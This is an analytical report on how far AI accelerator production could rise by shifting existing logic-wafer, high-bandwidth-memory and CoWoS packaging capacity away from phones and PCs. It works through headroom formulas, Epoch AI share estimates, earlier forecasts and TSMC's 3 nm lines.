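# Making more AI chips by reallocating existing semiconductor factory capacity: how much room there is, and what stands in the way

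## How an AI chip is made, and how to calculate the room for more

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the large amounts of parallel arithmetic that AI models need. The main examples are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. The plants that etch their circuits also make processors for phones, PCs and servers, and the companies that supply their memory also supply it for phones, cars and games consoles. The main components of accelerators have been in tight supply since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. A new chip factory (a fab) takes years to build, so making more accelerators sooner requires reallocation, which means giving existing capacity to AI chips and making less of something else. How many more accelerators this could produce depends on what goes into each one and how much of the supply of each component AI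 already uses.

### From wafer to finished package

Designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design accelerators but own no chip factories (fabs). They send their designs to a contract manufacturer, or foundry, which for nearly all leading accelerators is the Taiwanese company TSMC. Some designers also use an intermediary. Broadcom helps Google with its TPUs, and Marvell and Alchip help Amazon. The foundry gives each designer a "process design kit", the technical data for one of its manufacturing processes. A finished design therefore fits one node, or generation of process, such as TSMC's N5 (the 5 nm class) or N3 (3 nm).

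The fab starts with a blank silicon wafer, a disc 300 mm across. Machines lay down a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, and etch away whatever the pattern leaves exposed. They repeat this with different masks until the transistors are complete, then build up layers of metal wiring on top in a similar way. The whole sequence takes hundreds of steps. Advanced nodes also need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Because the fab processes each wafer as a whole, the industry measures capacity in wafer starts per month, regardless of which chips the wafers carry.

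One wafer produces dozens of usable accelerator dies, the rectangles of silicon that do the computing. These are called logic chips, to distinguish them from memory chips. Testing the wafer and cutting it up takes one to four weeks. In the methodology for its dataset on chip components, Epoch AI puts the yield, the share of dies that work, at 50 to 85 percent for advanced nodes, with lower yields for larger dies.

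Meanwhile three other companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the most expensive component of an accelerator. HBM is DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, stacked in layers with vertical connections running through the silicon. The memory makers ship the stacks to TSMC, which joins them to the logic dies in a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). The dies and stacks sit side by side on a silicon base, the interposer, which carries signals between them at high speed. This step also uses 300 mm wafers, each holding several packages. A package that fails here wastes working logic dies and memory, but yields are high, at 95 to 99 percent for the most mature version of CoWoS in Epoch AI's model. The accelerator then goes through final assembly and testing before it ships.

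In a March 2026 analysis of what limited AI chip output in 2025, Epoch AI assumed that TSMC makes the logic about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. The memory has to be on hand when packaging begins. Epoch AI's methodology for its components dataset instead uses 10 weeks for the logic, counted from the day the wafer is complete, and the accompanying FAQ gives 12. All of these are typical durations from public industry sources, and real ones differ by chip and by quarter. A foundry that switched wafers from phones to AI today would still get no extra accelerators for roughly four months, and probably longer, since the 10-week count leaves out all the time the wafer spends in the fab.

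The same methodology gives a simple way to turn accelerators into wafers:

logic wafers = accelerators ÷ (accelerators' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Suppose an accelerator uses two large dies and a wafer holds 60, enough for 30 accelerators. If 70 percent of the dies and 95 percent of the finished packages work, each wafer yields about 20 accelerators, so a million accelerators need about 50,000 wafers. Similar calculations, using packages per wafer or gigabytes of memory per chip instead of dies, give the packaging and HBM needed for a million accelerators.

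### Three ways to get more

To make more AI chips, a foundry can reallocate a running line, using the same tools and process to make accelerators instead of, for example, phone processors. Other customers lose those wafers, but if the accelerator design already exists, the only wait is the production time. The foundry can also convert a line by re-equipping it to run a different process, which takes longer and reduces the supply of whatever the line made before. Building a new fab takes no capacity from other customers, but C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, told analysts in remarks reproduced by SemiWiki that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up.

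TSMC is doing all of this at once. In the July *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei described three additional 3 nm fabs, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, the continuing conversion of 5 nm tools to 3 nm work, and flexible use of capacity across the 7, 5 and 3 nm nodes. Wei also mentioned getting more wafers out of the tools already installed. That gain comes from higher productivity rather than reallocation, and it would help phone makers just as much if TSMC gave them the extra wafers.

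### The headroom formula

Headroom here means the factor by which AI chip output could rise through reallocation alone. For a single input the arithmetic is short. If AI chips use a share *s* of the supply, and every other user gave up its part, AI would have the whole supply where it used to have *s* of it. Output could rise by at most

1 ÷ *s*

Reallocating all of an input to AI chips would allow a tenfold increase in their production if AI now uses a tenth of it, but only an 11 percent increase if AI already uses nine tenths.

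Nobody expects phone and PC makers to give up everything, so it helps to have a version for partial moves. If the other users hand over a fraction *r* of what they have, AI's supply rises by a factor of

1 + *r* × (1 − *s*) ÷ *s*

Reallocation increases AI's supply by a smaller percentage as AI's share of the total, *s*, grows. If *s* is 10 percent, moving a tenth of other users' supply to AI increases AI's supply by 90 percent. If *s* is 90 percent, moving a tenth increases it by about 1 percent.

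An accelerator needs logic, memory and packaging together, however, and surplus logic dies are no use without something to mount them on. Chip production, in the words of Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), "scales only as fast as the slowest link". So the headroom for finished accelerators is the smallest of the three factors:

headroom = the smallest of 1 ÷ *s*(logic), 1 ÷ *s*(memory) and 1 ÷ *s*(packaging)

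Suppose, using invented numbers, that the world makes a million accelerators a year, and that they take 10 percent of advanced logic wafers, 50 percent of suitable memory and 91 percent of advanced packaging. Giving AI all of this capacity would provide enough logic dies for 10 million accelerators, enough memory for 2 million and enough packaging for 1.1 million. Packaging would therefore limit production to 1.1 million accelerators, which would take 11 percent of the logic wafers instead of 10. The other 89 percent could still be used for phone and PC processors without reducing the number of accelerators. If a government or a foundry switched those wafers to accelerators too, there would be no capacity to package the extra dies.

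If TSMC then doubled its packaging capacity, packaging would allow 2.2 million accelerators, and memory would become the limit at two million. The gain from 1.1 million to two million would depend on the new packaging lines as well as on reallocated memory and logic, so only part of it could be credited to reallocation. The first calculation also doesn't prove that logic wafers will never matter.

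The invented shares are fairly close to the real ones. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 the four largest designers used over 90 percent of CoWoS capacity and HBM but only about 12 percent of advanced logic. Packaging was still a constraint in July 2026, when Wei told analysts that TSMC's packaging capacity "is so tight that now it limits my customers' growth".

The formula assumes that the inputs needed per accelerator are fixed, but they can change. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes that two accelerators can need very different amounts of memory, packaging and logic. Nvidia's H100 carries 80 GB of HBM, while its later B300 carries 288 GB. When memory is the scarce input, shifting towards chips that need less of it would raise the number of accelerators, though each might be less useful. Such a shift takes a new design or at least a change in the product mix, so the assumption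 is a fair approximation over a few months but not over several years.

### Measuring the share

Nobody publishes *s*. Epoch AI estimates how many accelerators Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon produced, converts them into wafers, packages and memory with formulas like the one above, and divides by an estimate of total supply. The remainder goes into a row labelled "Other", which Epoch AI warns against reading as spare capacity. It contains any idle lines, but also processors for Apple and Qualcomm, modelling errors, and accelerators from designers that Epoch AI does not track, such as Meta, Microsoft and Huawei. Those accelerators are already AI chips, so leaving them out of *s* overstates the room for more. If the four big designers used 10 percent of an input and smaller AI designers used another 2 percent, the true factor would be 8.3, not 10.

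The supply figures also measure different things. For logic, Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue from each node by an estimated price per wafer, about $20,000 at 3 nm, and scales up for other manufacturers. This gives the number of wafers sold, which leaves out the capacity of any idle lines. For packaging, it uses analysts' estimates of monthly capacity, which include idle lines, so these count as room for more production.

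Errors matter most for inputs with the least room. If an analyst overstates an input's total supply by 10 percent, the factor comes out 10 percent too high. This changes little for an input that allows a tenfold increase, but it accounts for all the apparent room when the calculated factor is only 1.1.

### Busy lines with headroom, idle lines without

Manufacturers measure how busy a fab is by its utilisation, the wafers it processes as a share of its rated capacity. Utilisation is a poor guide to how many more AI chips a fab could make. A 3 nm line that runs at 100 percent, with nine wafers in ten used for phone processors and the rest for AI chips, has no spare capacity, but its output of AI dies could rise tenfold if the phone companies gave up their share. The machines already do the right kind of work, so the obstacle is commercial and depends on who has a contract and who would give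 it up.

An idle line, on the other hand, may be no use for making AI chips, often because it runs the wrong process. Wei said in July 2026 that demand at mature nodes, the older processes, was "not that strong" outside areas such as power-management chips and image sensors, so some of that capacity is presumably idle. But all four designers in Epoch AI's data build their leading accelerators on 3 or 5 nm processes, which a line for older commodity chips cannot run.

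Even a line with a suitable process may add little usable capacity if its yield is low. If 20 percent of large dies work on one line and 70 percent work on a competitor's, the first line needs three and a half times as many wafers for each good die. Its 10,000 wafer starts a month would produce as many good dies as about 2,900 at the competitor's fab. Counts of wafer capacity by node don't account for this difference.

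A chip designed for TSMC's 3 nm process can't be made on another company's line, even one of the same nominal generation, until much of the design work is redone with that company's design kit. Wei estimated that adopting a foundry's technology takes about five years, from test chips to high-volume production. That estimate includes preparing new capacity as well as redesigning the chip, and Wei has an obvious interest in customers believing it. But IAPS puts design alone at a year or more, and even that delay would prevent an idle line from quickly producing accelerators unless a customer had already prepared a chip for it.

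### What a one-off gain is worth

A gain of 16 percent is small compared with the recent growth in AI computing power. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

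At 2.5-fold a year, output after *m* months has grown by a factor of 2.5 to the power *m*/12. Setting that equal to a headroom factor *H* and solving for *m* gives

*m* = 12 × ln *H* ÷ ln 2.5

For *H* = 1.16, the logarithms are 0.148 and 0.916. Their ratio is 0.162 years, so the gain equals about two months of ordinary growth.

| AI's share of the scarcest input | Headroom factor | Months of growth at 2.5-fold a year |
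|---|---|---|
| 91% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 86% | 1.16 | 1.9 |
| 67% | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 2 | 9.1 |
| 10% | 10 | 30 |
| 1% | 100 | 60 |

The industry can gain these months only once. A complete reallocation would put AI output two months (or nine, or thirty) ahead of where it would have been, but later growth would have to come from new capacity and better chips, because no other customers would be left to take wafers from. The gain would also take about 16 weeks to arrive, the time between making the logic and shipping the accelerator, and growth at the 2.5-fold rate would add about a third to output in that time anyway.

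Epoch AI estimates that AI's share of advanced logic wafers rose between 2024 and 2025, so some of the 2.5-fold growth came from reallocation. A forecaster who extends that growth trend and then multiplies by the headroom factor would count some of the reallocation twice.

The 2.5-fold figure measures growth in the new computing power added each quarter, not in the total stock of AI computing power, which Epoch AI earlier estimated had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The 2.5-fold figure also includes gains from both more chips and better chips, but reallocation supplies only more chips. Epoch AI estimates that performance per chip has improved about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. If that long-run rate holds for the chips now on sale, which is a rough assumption, the number of chips grows only about 1.6-fold a year, and a 1.16-fold gain is worth about four months of growth in chip numbers.

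## The 2023 estimate of a hundredfold reserve, and the packaging shortage that followed

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) includes an early estimate of this headroom. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that if AI became valuable enough, production of Nvidia's GPUs could "theoretically" rise about 100-fold without new fabs, by taking wafers from iPhones, laptops and other products. The essay is mainly about whether AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They multiplied the probabilities of ten events they thought necessary for this, including a huge increase in the production of chips and electricity, and arrived at 0.4 percent. Sanders had advised semiconductor companies as a consultant before joining OpenAI, and the essay discusses at length how slowly the industry builds fabs.

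### Where the hundredfold came from

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their supply figure on two press reports from 2022. One put TSMC's 5 nm output at 150,000 wafers a month. The other put Samsung's combined 5 and 7 nm output at 60,000 a month, and they assumed half of that was 5 nm. The total is 180,000 wafers a month, or about 2 million a year, from lines that were already more than 90 percent full.

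To estimate demand, they divided Nvidia's data-centre revenue, then about $16 billion a year, by about $16,000, the price of an A100 (the GPU that preceded the H100). That gives a million A100s. At 50 to a wafer, these would need 20,000 wafers, or 1 percent of the 2 million. Nvidia's sales in 2023 would include 7 nm chips as well as 5 nm ones, so they added 7 nm production by doubling the total to 4 million wafers, which lowered the share to "perhaps" 0.5 percent. They called this figure very rough but probably right to within a factor of ten.

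By the 1 ÷ *s* formula, a share of 0.5 percent allows a 200-fold increase. The hundredfold figure matches the 1 percent share they had before the doubling. They don't explain the difference, but it hardly matters in an estimate this loose. Both versions also leave out Google and the other designers of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used about three quarters of the logic wafers that went to the four largest designers in 2025. If the same was true in early 2023, the share rises from 1 percent to about 1.35 percent, and the possible increase falls from 100-fold to 74-fold.

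The hundredfold figure was an upper limit, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders didn't expect anyone to reach it quickly. They guessed that an order for about 100,000 GPUs would take months to years and involve "a serious negotiation" between Nvidia and TSMC, and that an order for 10 million would need new fabs. The bigger problem is that the calculation counts only logic wafers.

A year later Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar estimate in the essay series *Situational Awareness*. The chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* covers all AI chips, which he expected to total the equivalent of 5 to 10 million H100s in 2024. At about 35 chips per wafer, that year's output would need 150,000 to 300,000 wafers. He put TSMC's capacity at 400,000 wafers a month across 7, 5 and 3 nm, or 250,000 without the 7 nm lines. AI's share was therefore between 3 and 10 percent,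 and the headroom in logic was tenfold to 33-fold. Much of the fall from the hundredfold estimate came from the growth of AI chip production in the meantime.

Aschenbrenner also noticed the omission. Packaging and HBM were "already key bottlenecks", and there was less existing capacity to draw on because the industry had built them mainly for AI. *Situational Awareness* doesn't quantify this, but Epoch AI did in 2026.

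### How Epoch AI counted

TSMC reports its wafer revenue by node. In the fourth quarter of 2025 it earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers and $10.08 billion from 5 nm wafers. At Epoch AI's central prices of $20,000 and $17,500 a wafer, that comes to 400,000 and 576,000 wafers. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC makes 90 percent of the world's wafers at these nodes, which brings the world total for the quarter to about 1.09 million. The quarterly totals add up to about 2.5 million wafers in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, so the 2 million that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave for 2022 looks reasonable.

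The estimate's weak point is the assumed price per wafer. At $22,000, the top of Epoch AI's range, the number of 3 nm wafers for that quarter drops from 400,000 to 364,000. Epoch AI's estimates of TSMC's 3 nm shipments in 2025 are 4 to 13 percent higher in every quarter than those of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. One possible reason is that Epoch AI uses a fixed price, while the real average changes with the mix of customers and process variants.

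On the demand side, Epoch AI divides each designer's revenue by estimated selling prices to get the number of chips of each type. It assigns these chips to the earlier quarter in which the factories made them, then adds chips that had been made but not sold. There were many unsold chips in 2025. US export rules left Nvidia with 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20s, a GPU made for the Chinese market, and Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of the year. These chips had used wafers, memory and packaging, so a count based on sales alone would understate AI's share. Epoch AI then uses die sizes and yields to convert the chip counts into logic wafers. For packaging, it calculates how many interposers fit on a wafer from the area of the dies and memory stacks on each interposer.

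Almost every number in this chain is uncertain, so Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation. According to its guide to the data, the simulation picks a value for each input from a plausible range, calculates the shares, and repeats this 10,000 times. The median result is the estimate, and the central 90 percent of results form the confidence interval. In its March 2026 analysis, Epoch AI drew each input independently, so errors partly cancel out. If the actual errors push the result in the same direction, the true uncertainty is wider than the interval.

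Epoch AI also compares its results with those of outside analysts. For 2025, it estimates that AMD's chips account for 55,000 packaging wafers, compared with JP Morgan's 52,000. It estimates 81,000 for Google's TPUs, while JP Morgan gives 96,000 for Broadcom, which may include chips for Meta. Epoch AI's estimates of AMD's and Google's shares also match SemiWiki's, but this is weaker support than it seems, because Epoch AI calculates the shares by dividing by capacity figures that come partly from SemiWiki.

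### Three sets of shares for one year

Epoch AI's published results for 2025 differ slightly among the March analysis, the May announcement *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), and the methodology for the same dataset.

| AI's share in 2025 (four largest designers) | Advanced logic | CoWoS | HBM, by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| March analysis | about 12% | over 90% | over 90% |
| May announcement | about 11% | 80–85% | nearly all, in the second half |
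| Methodology | about 10% | 87% | about 90% |

The figures for CoWoS differ because the 80 to 85 percent describes only the second quarter onward, when the shares were 83, 86 and 84 percent. The first-quarter share was 99 percent, which raises the average for the year to 87 percent.

The March figure is higher at least partly because it measures supply over an earlier twelve months. To match supply to the chips that shipped in 2025, the March analysis moved the supply window back by eight weeks for packaging and sixteen for logic. Capacity was growing fast, so the earlier windows contain fewer wafers. They include 580,000 to 625,000 packaging wafers, compared with about 645,000 for the calendar year, and 3.2 to 3.5 million logic wafers, compared with 3.8 million. With the calendar-year totals, the same number of AI wafers would be about 10.5 percent of logic supply instead of 12, and 87 percent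 of packaging supply instead of 93. Epoch AI also changed how it treats unfinished chips, which probably explains some of the difference.

The figures for 2024 do conflict. The announcement again gives about 11 percent of logic, but the methodology gives 7.1 percent. The lower figure fits Epoch AI's own spending estimate, since $3.1 billion at about $17,500 a wafer buys 177,000 wafers, or 7 percent of 2.5 million. It also falls within Aschenbrenner's range.

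### How much of the logic reserve AI could use

By the methodology's figures for 2025, reallocation could have multiplied AI's supply of advanced logic by 10, packaging by 1.15 and memory by 1.11. Memory had the least room to grow, so reallocation could have raised accelerator output by at most 11 percent. AI's share of advanced logic wafers would then have risen from 10 to 11.1 percent, which would have taken about one in every 80 of the wafers that went to phones, PCs and other products.

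In individual quarters the limit was tighter still, and the scarcest input changed.

| Period | AI's share of CoWoS | AI's share of HBM | Scarcest input | Headroom factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% | packaging | 1.02 |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 85% | packaging | 1.01 |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% | memory | 1.03 |
| All of 2025 | 87% | 90% | memory | 1.11 |

Epoch AI trusts its annual figures more than its quarterly ones. Packaging demand in the first quarter of 2025 was so close to supply that AI used more than the total supply in many of the simulation runs, and the memory share for the fourth quarter depends heavily on how one interprets Nvidia's year-end inventory. Not all of the 36 percent of HBM that went elsewhere in late 2024 was available to reallocate. Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before US export controls took effect that December, and much of it was for AI chips.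 The table also holds HBM supply fixed, although memory makers can produce more HBM by making less ordinary DRAM.

Over a longer period, the logic reserve turned out to be real. Nvidia used 7.4 percent of advanced logic in 2025, or about 280,000 wafers. That is 14 times the 20,000 that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated in early 2023, while world production at these nodes had not quite doubled. TSMC's expansion of its packaging capacity allowed this growth, and the supply of logic wafers did not limit it.

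Other chip buyers as a group gave up few, if any, wafers to AI in 2025. By the figures in Epoch AI's methodology, the four designers used about 206,000 more logic wafers than in 2024, while the total supply grew by 1.3 million. AI took about 15 percent of the increase, twice its share of the previous year's production, and everyone else together still got more wafers than before. Some of the increase in supply may be higher prices that the method counts as extra wafers. Even so, AI's gain appears to have come much more from a larger share of new supply than from wafers taken from phones.

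### Why packaging had so little to take from

An accelerator needs dense, short connections between its logic and its memory, which an ordinary chip package can't provide. Most phone and PC processors don't need these connections, so their makers use cheaper packaging instead of CoWoS. Epoch AI wrote in the May announcement that a designer short of logic could outbid other customers for wafers, while one short of packaging or HBM had to wait for new capacity.

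About 13 percent of CoWoS capacity in 2025 did not go to the four big designers, but little of that was available to reallocate. Some went to AI chips from companies that Epoch AI doesn't track. Chips for Meta would account for about 2 percent of the year's supply if they made up the whole gap between JP Morgan's figure for Broadcom and Epoch AI's figure for Google.

Another part of the capacity was idle for a while because TSMC was adding lines faster than customers could fill them, and some of it was the wrong kind. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs use CoWoS-L, a version designed for packages with several large dies. In mid-2025, according to industry reports that Epoch AI cites, stocks of the older CoWoS-S built up while CoWoS-L remained tight. At the October 2025 earnings call, TSMC's managers still described capacity for AI as very tight in both wafer production and packaging, according to VectorShift's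 *2025 q3 summary*.

Moving packaging capacity from one AI chip designer to another changes who gets accelerators but adds little to the total number made. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects such a shift in 2027, because its analysts think demand for processors to run AI agents will raise AMD's use of CoWoS and reduce Nvidia's share. Better yields can't add much either. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) puts the yield above 98 percent, so a perfect process would add about 2 percent at most.

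### New lines, other packagers and Intel

The shortage eased because TSMC built more CoWoS capacity. TSMC doesn't publish its capacity figures, so Epoch AI relies on analysts' year-end estimates for 2023 to 2025 and a forecast for 2026. More recent reports give higher figures. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a September summary of a story in the Taiwanese outlet TechNews, gives 130,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026 and a plan for 260,000 by 2028. Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) attributes its 2027 figure of at least 200,000 to market chatter.

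| Date | CoWoS capacity, wafers a month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2026 (forecast) | 90,000–110,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2026 (later forecast) | 130,000 | AsiaAI.FYI |
| During 2027 (market talk) | at least 200,000 | Chen |
| By 2028 (plan) | 260,000 | AsiaAI.FYI |

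Packaging capacity rose almost fivefold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025. No advanced logic fab could grow that fast, because a new fab takes years to build and ramp up, whereas packaging equipment takes seven to nine months to arrive, by Chen's account. Aschenbrenner predicted this in *Situational Awareness* in 2024, writing that packaging and memory were "comparatively 'easy' to scale" and that TSMC was already putting up new buildings for CoWoS.

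Growth in wafers per month overstates growth in accelerators, though, because packages are getting bigger. Package size is usually measured in reticles, where one reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, about 858 square millimetres. Wei told analysts in October 2026 that TSMC was producing five-reticle packages and developing nine- and fourteen-reticle versions, according to the Chinese-language transcript published by Zhang (张) in *台积电法说会*. By area alone, ignoring waste at the edges, a 300 mm wafer has room for 16 five-reticle packages but only five fourteen-reticle ones. Each larger package does more computing, so computing capacity per wafer falls less than the number of packages does. TSMC is also working on CoPoS, which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel, to keep the cost of these packages down.

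Other companies that specialise in packaging and testing chips can do some of the work. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), a SemiAnalysis report from March, lists the Taiwanese company ASE, its subsidiary SPIL, and the American company Amkor. All three have done CoWoS work before. When news came that the US would license H200 sales to China, Nvidia had Amkor package the chips.

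Intel offers a substitute called EMIB, which joins neighbouring dies through small silicon bridges set into the base of the package and so needs no full-size interposer. Chiam and colleagues report that Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPU are adopting it to different degrees. By September 2026, according to AsiaAI.FYI, Nvidia and the large cloud companies were also looking to UMC, a Taiwanese foundry that works at older nodes.

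This outside capacity is the closest thing packaging has to a reserve. Epoch AI's figures leave it out because they measure only AI's share of TSMC's CoWoS lines, so the true headroom in advanced packaging in 2025 was somewhat larger than 1.15, though it is hard to tell by how much. In July, Wang (2026) reported in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* that the outside packagers are now expanding too. Whatever they build is new capacity, with the same wait for equipment.

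### Packaging or wafers in late 2026

In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues wrote that the packaging phase of the shortage was largely over, with CoWoS "tight but easing". Wafers at TSMC's 3 nm node had become the main bottleneck, because all the big designers were moving their accelerators there at once and AI was on course to take more than half of the node's output. In May the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also identified chip manufacturing as the limit on new computing power. CNAS (2026) quotes a Broadcom executive who said TSMC was reaching its capacity limits, and Wei, who said, "The bottleneck is TSMC's wafer supply, not the power consumption." Wei was comparing wafers with electricity, however, so his remark does little to show whether wafers or packaging ran short first.

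By July Wei was telling analysts that packaging was limiting TSMC's customers. According to Wang, Wei made the "extremely tight" remark in an answer about competition from Intel's EMIB, which gave Wei a reason to stress how much demand TSMC already had. But other reports agree with the remark. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) described shortages in both advanced nodes and CoWoS that month, and in September *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) found all three in short supply.

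At the end of October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* still called packaging one of the most constrained parts of the supply chain. TSMC has not confirmed the increase, which would probably not reduce demand much. Epoch AI estimates that CoWoS made up $8.3 billion of the $52.1 billion the four designers spent on components in 2025, so a 20 percent increase would have raised their component spending by about 3 percent.

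The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC plans its CoWoS lines around the 3 nm wafers it expects to make, since packaging capacity without dies to fill it would be wasted money. With the two matched this closely, both can be short at once, and a small surprise in either can decide which one holds up shipments in a given quarter. The tightest constraint also differs between chip designers because, as CNAS notes, it depends on the contracts and assets each company already has.

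Old figures can mislead. *Measured from the feed*, a November 2026 paper on AI video generation, uses Epoch AI's share figures for 2025 to argue that growth in packaging and memory would have to come from new factories that take several years to build. It treats advanced logic as the looser constraint so far. Its view of logic fits 2025 fairly well, but several years is too pessimistic for packaging, since TSMC nearly doubled its packaging capacity in 2025 alone.

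The gap between the bottlenecks matters more for reallocation than their order. In early 2025, giving AI designers all of TSMC's phone wafers would have increased accelerator shipments by only about 1 percent, because packaging was the limit. By late 2026, packaging capacity was roughly two and a half to three and a half times as large, depending on the forecast, and still growing. Amkor, ASE and Intel were also taking some of the overflow. A 3 nm wafer taken from a phone maker therefore had a better chance of ending up in a finished accelerator, though it still needed packaging capacity that no other AI chip was waiting for.

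## Phone and PC wafers on TSMC's 3 nm lines

TSMC built its 3 nm (N3) lines mainly for phone and PC processors, and they began to bring in revenue in 2023. The early customers were Apple (iPhones and Macs), Qualcomm and MediaTek (Android phones), and Intel (PCs). Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD have since moved their accelerators onto the same lines. The lines need no re-equipping to make accelerators, so if reallocation can raise AI chip output quickly anywhere, it should be able to do so here.

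### Why the accelerators arrived together

Phone chips usually go first onto a new process because they are small. In the simplest model of yield, defects land on the wafer at random, and the share of dies without a defect is

yield = e^(−*A* × *D*)

where *A* is the area of the die and *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. Suppose a young process leaves 0.2 defects per square centimetre (an invented figure). A phone processor of 1 square centimetre then has a yield of 82 percent. A die of 8.6 square centimetres, about the largest a lithography machine can expose at once, has a yield of 18 percent. If the foundry cuts the defects to 0.05 per square centimetre, the yields rise to 95 and 65 percent. A phone maker gains little by waiting for this, but the designer of a large accelerator gains a great deal.

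According to Chiam and colleagues, the first version of N3, called N3B, had yield problems and cost too much for the density it offered, and more customers came once TSMC had N3E, a simpler version with far fewer EUV layers. Google's TPU v7 uses N3E and was already in production in 2025. Amazon's Trainium3 and Nvidia's Rubin, the successor to its Blackwell GPUs, use the N3P variant. AMD's MI350X also uses N3, as do parts of its successor, the MI400.

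Accelerator designers want a denser node because their dies can't get any bigger. Once a die fills the 26 by 33 mm area that a lithography machine can expose, designers can add computing power only by improving the design, shrinking the transistors or using more dies. But data moves more slowly between dies than within one. In the March 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel said that data moves within a chip at tens of terabytes a second or more, between nearby chips at about one terabyte a second, and between racks at about a tenth of that. Patel founded SemiAnalysis, which published Chiam and colleagues' report. Nvidia had already made two generations of GPUs, Hopper and Blackwell, at the 5 nm node, so a move to 3 nm was due.

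Chiam and colleagues point out that the AI building boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025. By March 2026, the company lacked the cleanroom space for more 3 nm machines, and they expected it to fall short of demand for another two years. During that time, one customer could get more 3 nm wafers only if another gave some up.

### What the 60 and 86 percent count

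Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60 percent of N3 output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. Most of the rest goes to phone processors and to CPUs, the general-purpose processors in PCs and servers.

They count every N3 chip that goes into an AI data centre, including accelerators, the host CPUs that work alongside them, such as Nvidia's Vera, and networking chips, such as the switches that link Rubin GPUs. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026) gives the 86 percent as the share of accelerators alone, which overstates their share by the amount the other chips use.

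These percentages are also not comparable with Epoch AI's figure of 10 to 12 percent for 2025, which covers only four designers' accelerators and divides by the combined output of the 5 nm and 3 nm nodes. Comparing them directly would make it look as if AI's share had grown five- or sixfold in a year.

AI's 60 percent of N3 wafers is a much smaller share of the world's combined 3 and 5 nm output. Chiam and colleagues put phone makers' use of N3 at 437,000 wafers in 2026. If phones accounted for the entire 40 percent that AI doesn't use, N3 output would be about 1.1 million wafers, and the real figure must be higher because PC chips and other CPUs also come out of that 40 percent. Epoch AI's estimate of TSMC's N3 output in the last quarter of 2025, 400,000 wafers, comes to 1.6 million a year. Sixty percent of that is 960,000 wafers, or roughly 22 percent of the world's combined 3 and 5 nm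 output at the same quarterly rate. AI's full share of the two nodes would be higher, because TSMC still makes Blackwell GPUs at 5 nm, and Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more of those than Rubins in 2026.

The broad count of chips has an advantage for estimating headroom, because an AI company that wants more working systems needs more CPUs and switches along with the GPUs, and the CPUs and switches now use N3 wafers too.

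### From phone wafers to GPUs and gigawatts

Chiam and colleagues worked out how many accelerators TSMC could make if it moved 5 or 25 percent of the phone wafers to AI. Data-centre capacity is usually measured in electric power, and Patel gives a way to convert wafers to that measure. A gigawatt of Rubin systems takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 DRAM wafers. The bottom row of the table scales up the 25 percent case.

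| Phone wafers moved | N3 wafers | Extra Rubin GPUs | Or extra TPU v7s | Power, if Rubin | DRAM wafers needed, if Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22,000 | 0.1 million | 0.3 million | 0.4 GW | 68,000 |
| 25% | 109,000 | 0.7 million | 1.5 million | 2.0 GW | 338,000 |
| 100% | 437,000 | 2.8 million | 6 million | 7.9 GW | 1.35 million |

Moving 5 percent is within the normal slack in phone orders. According to Patel, Apple has traditionally ordered about 10 percent more than it needed and cut back during the year. Moving 25 percent would take either a slump in phone sales or a decision to make fewer phone chips.

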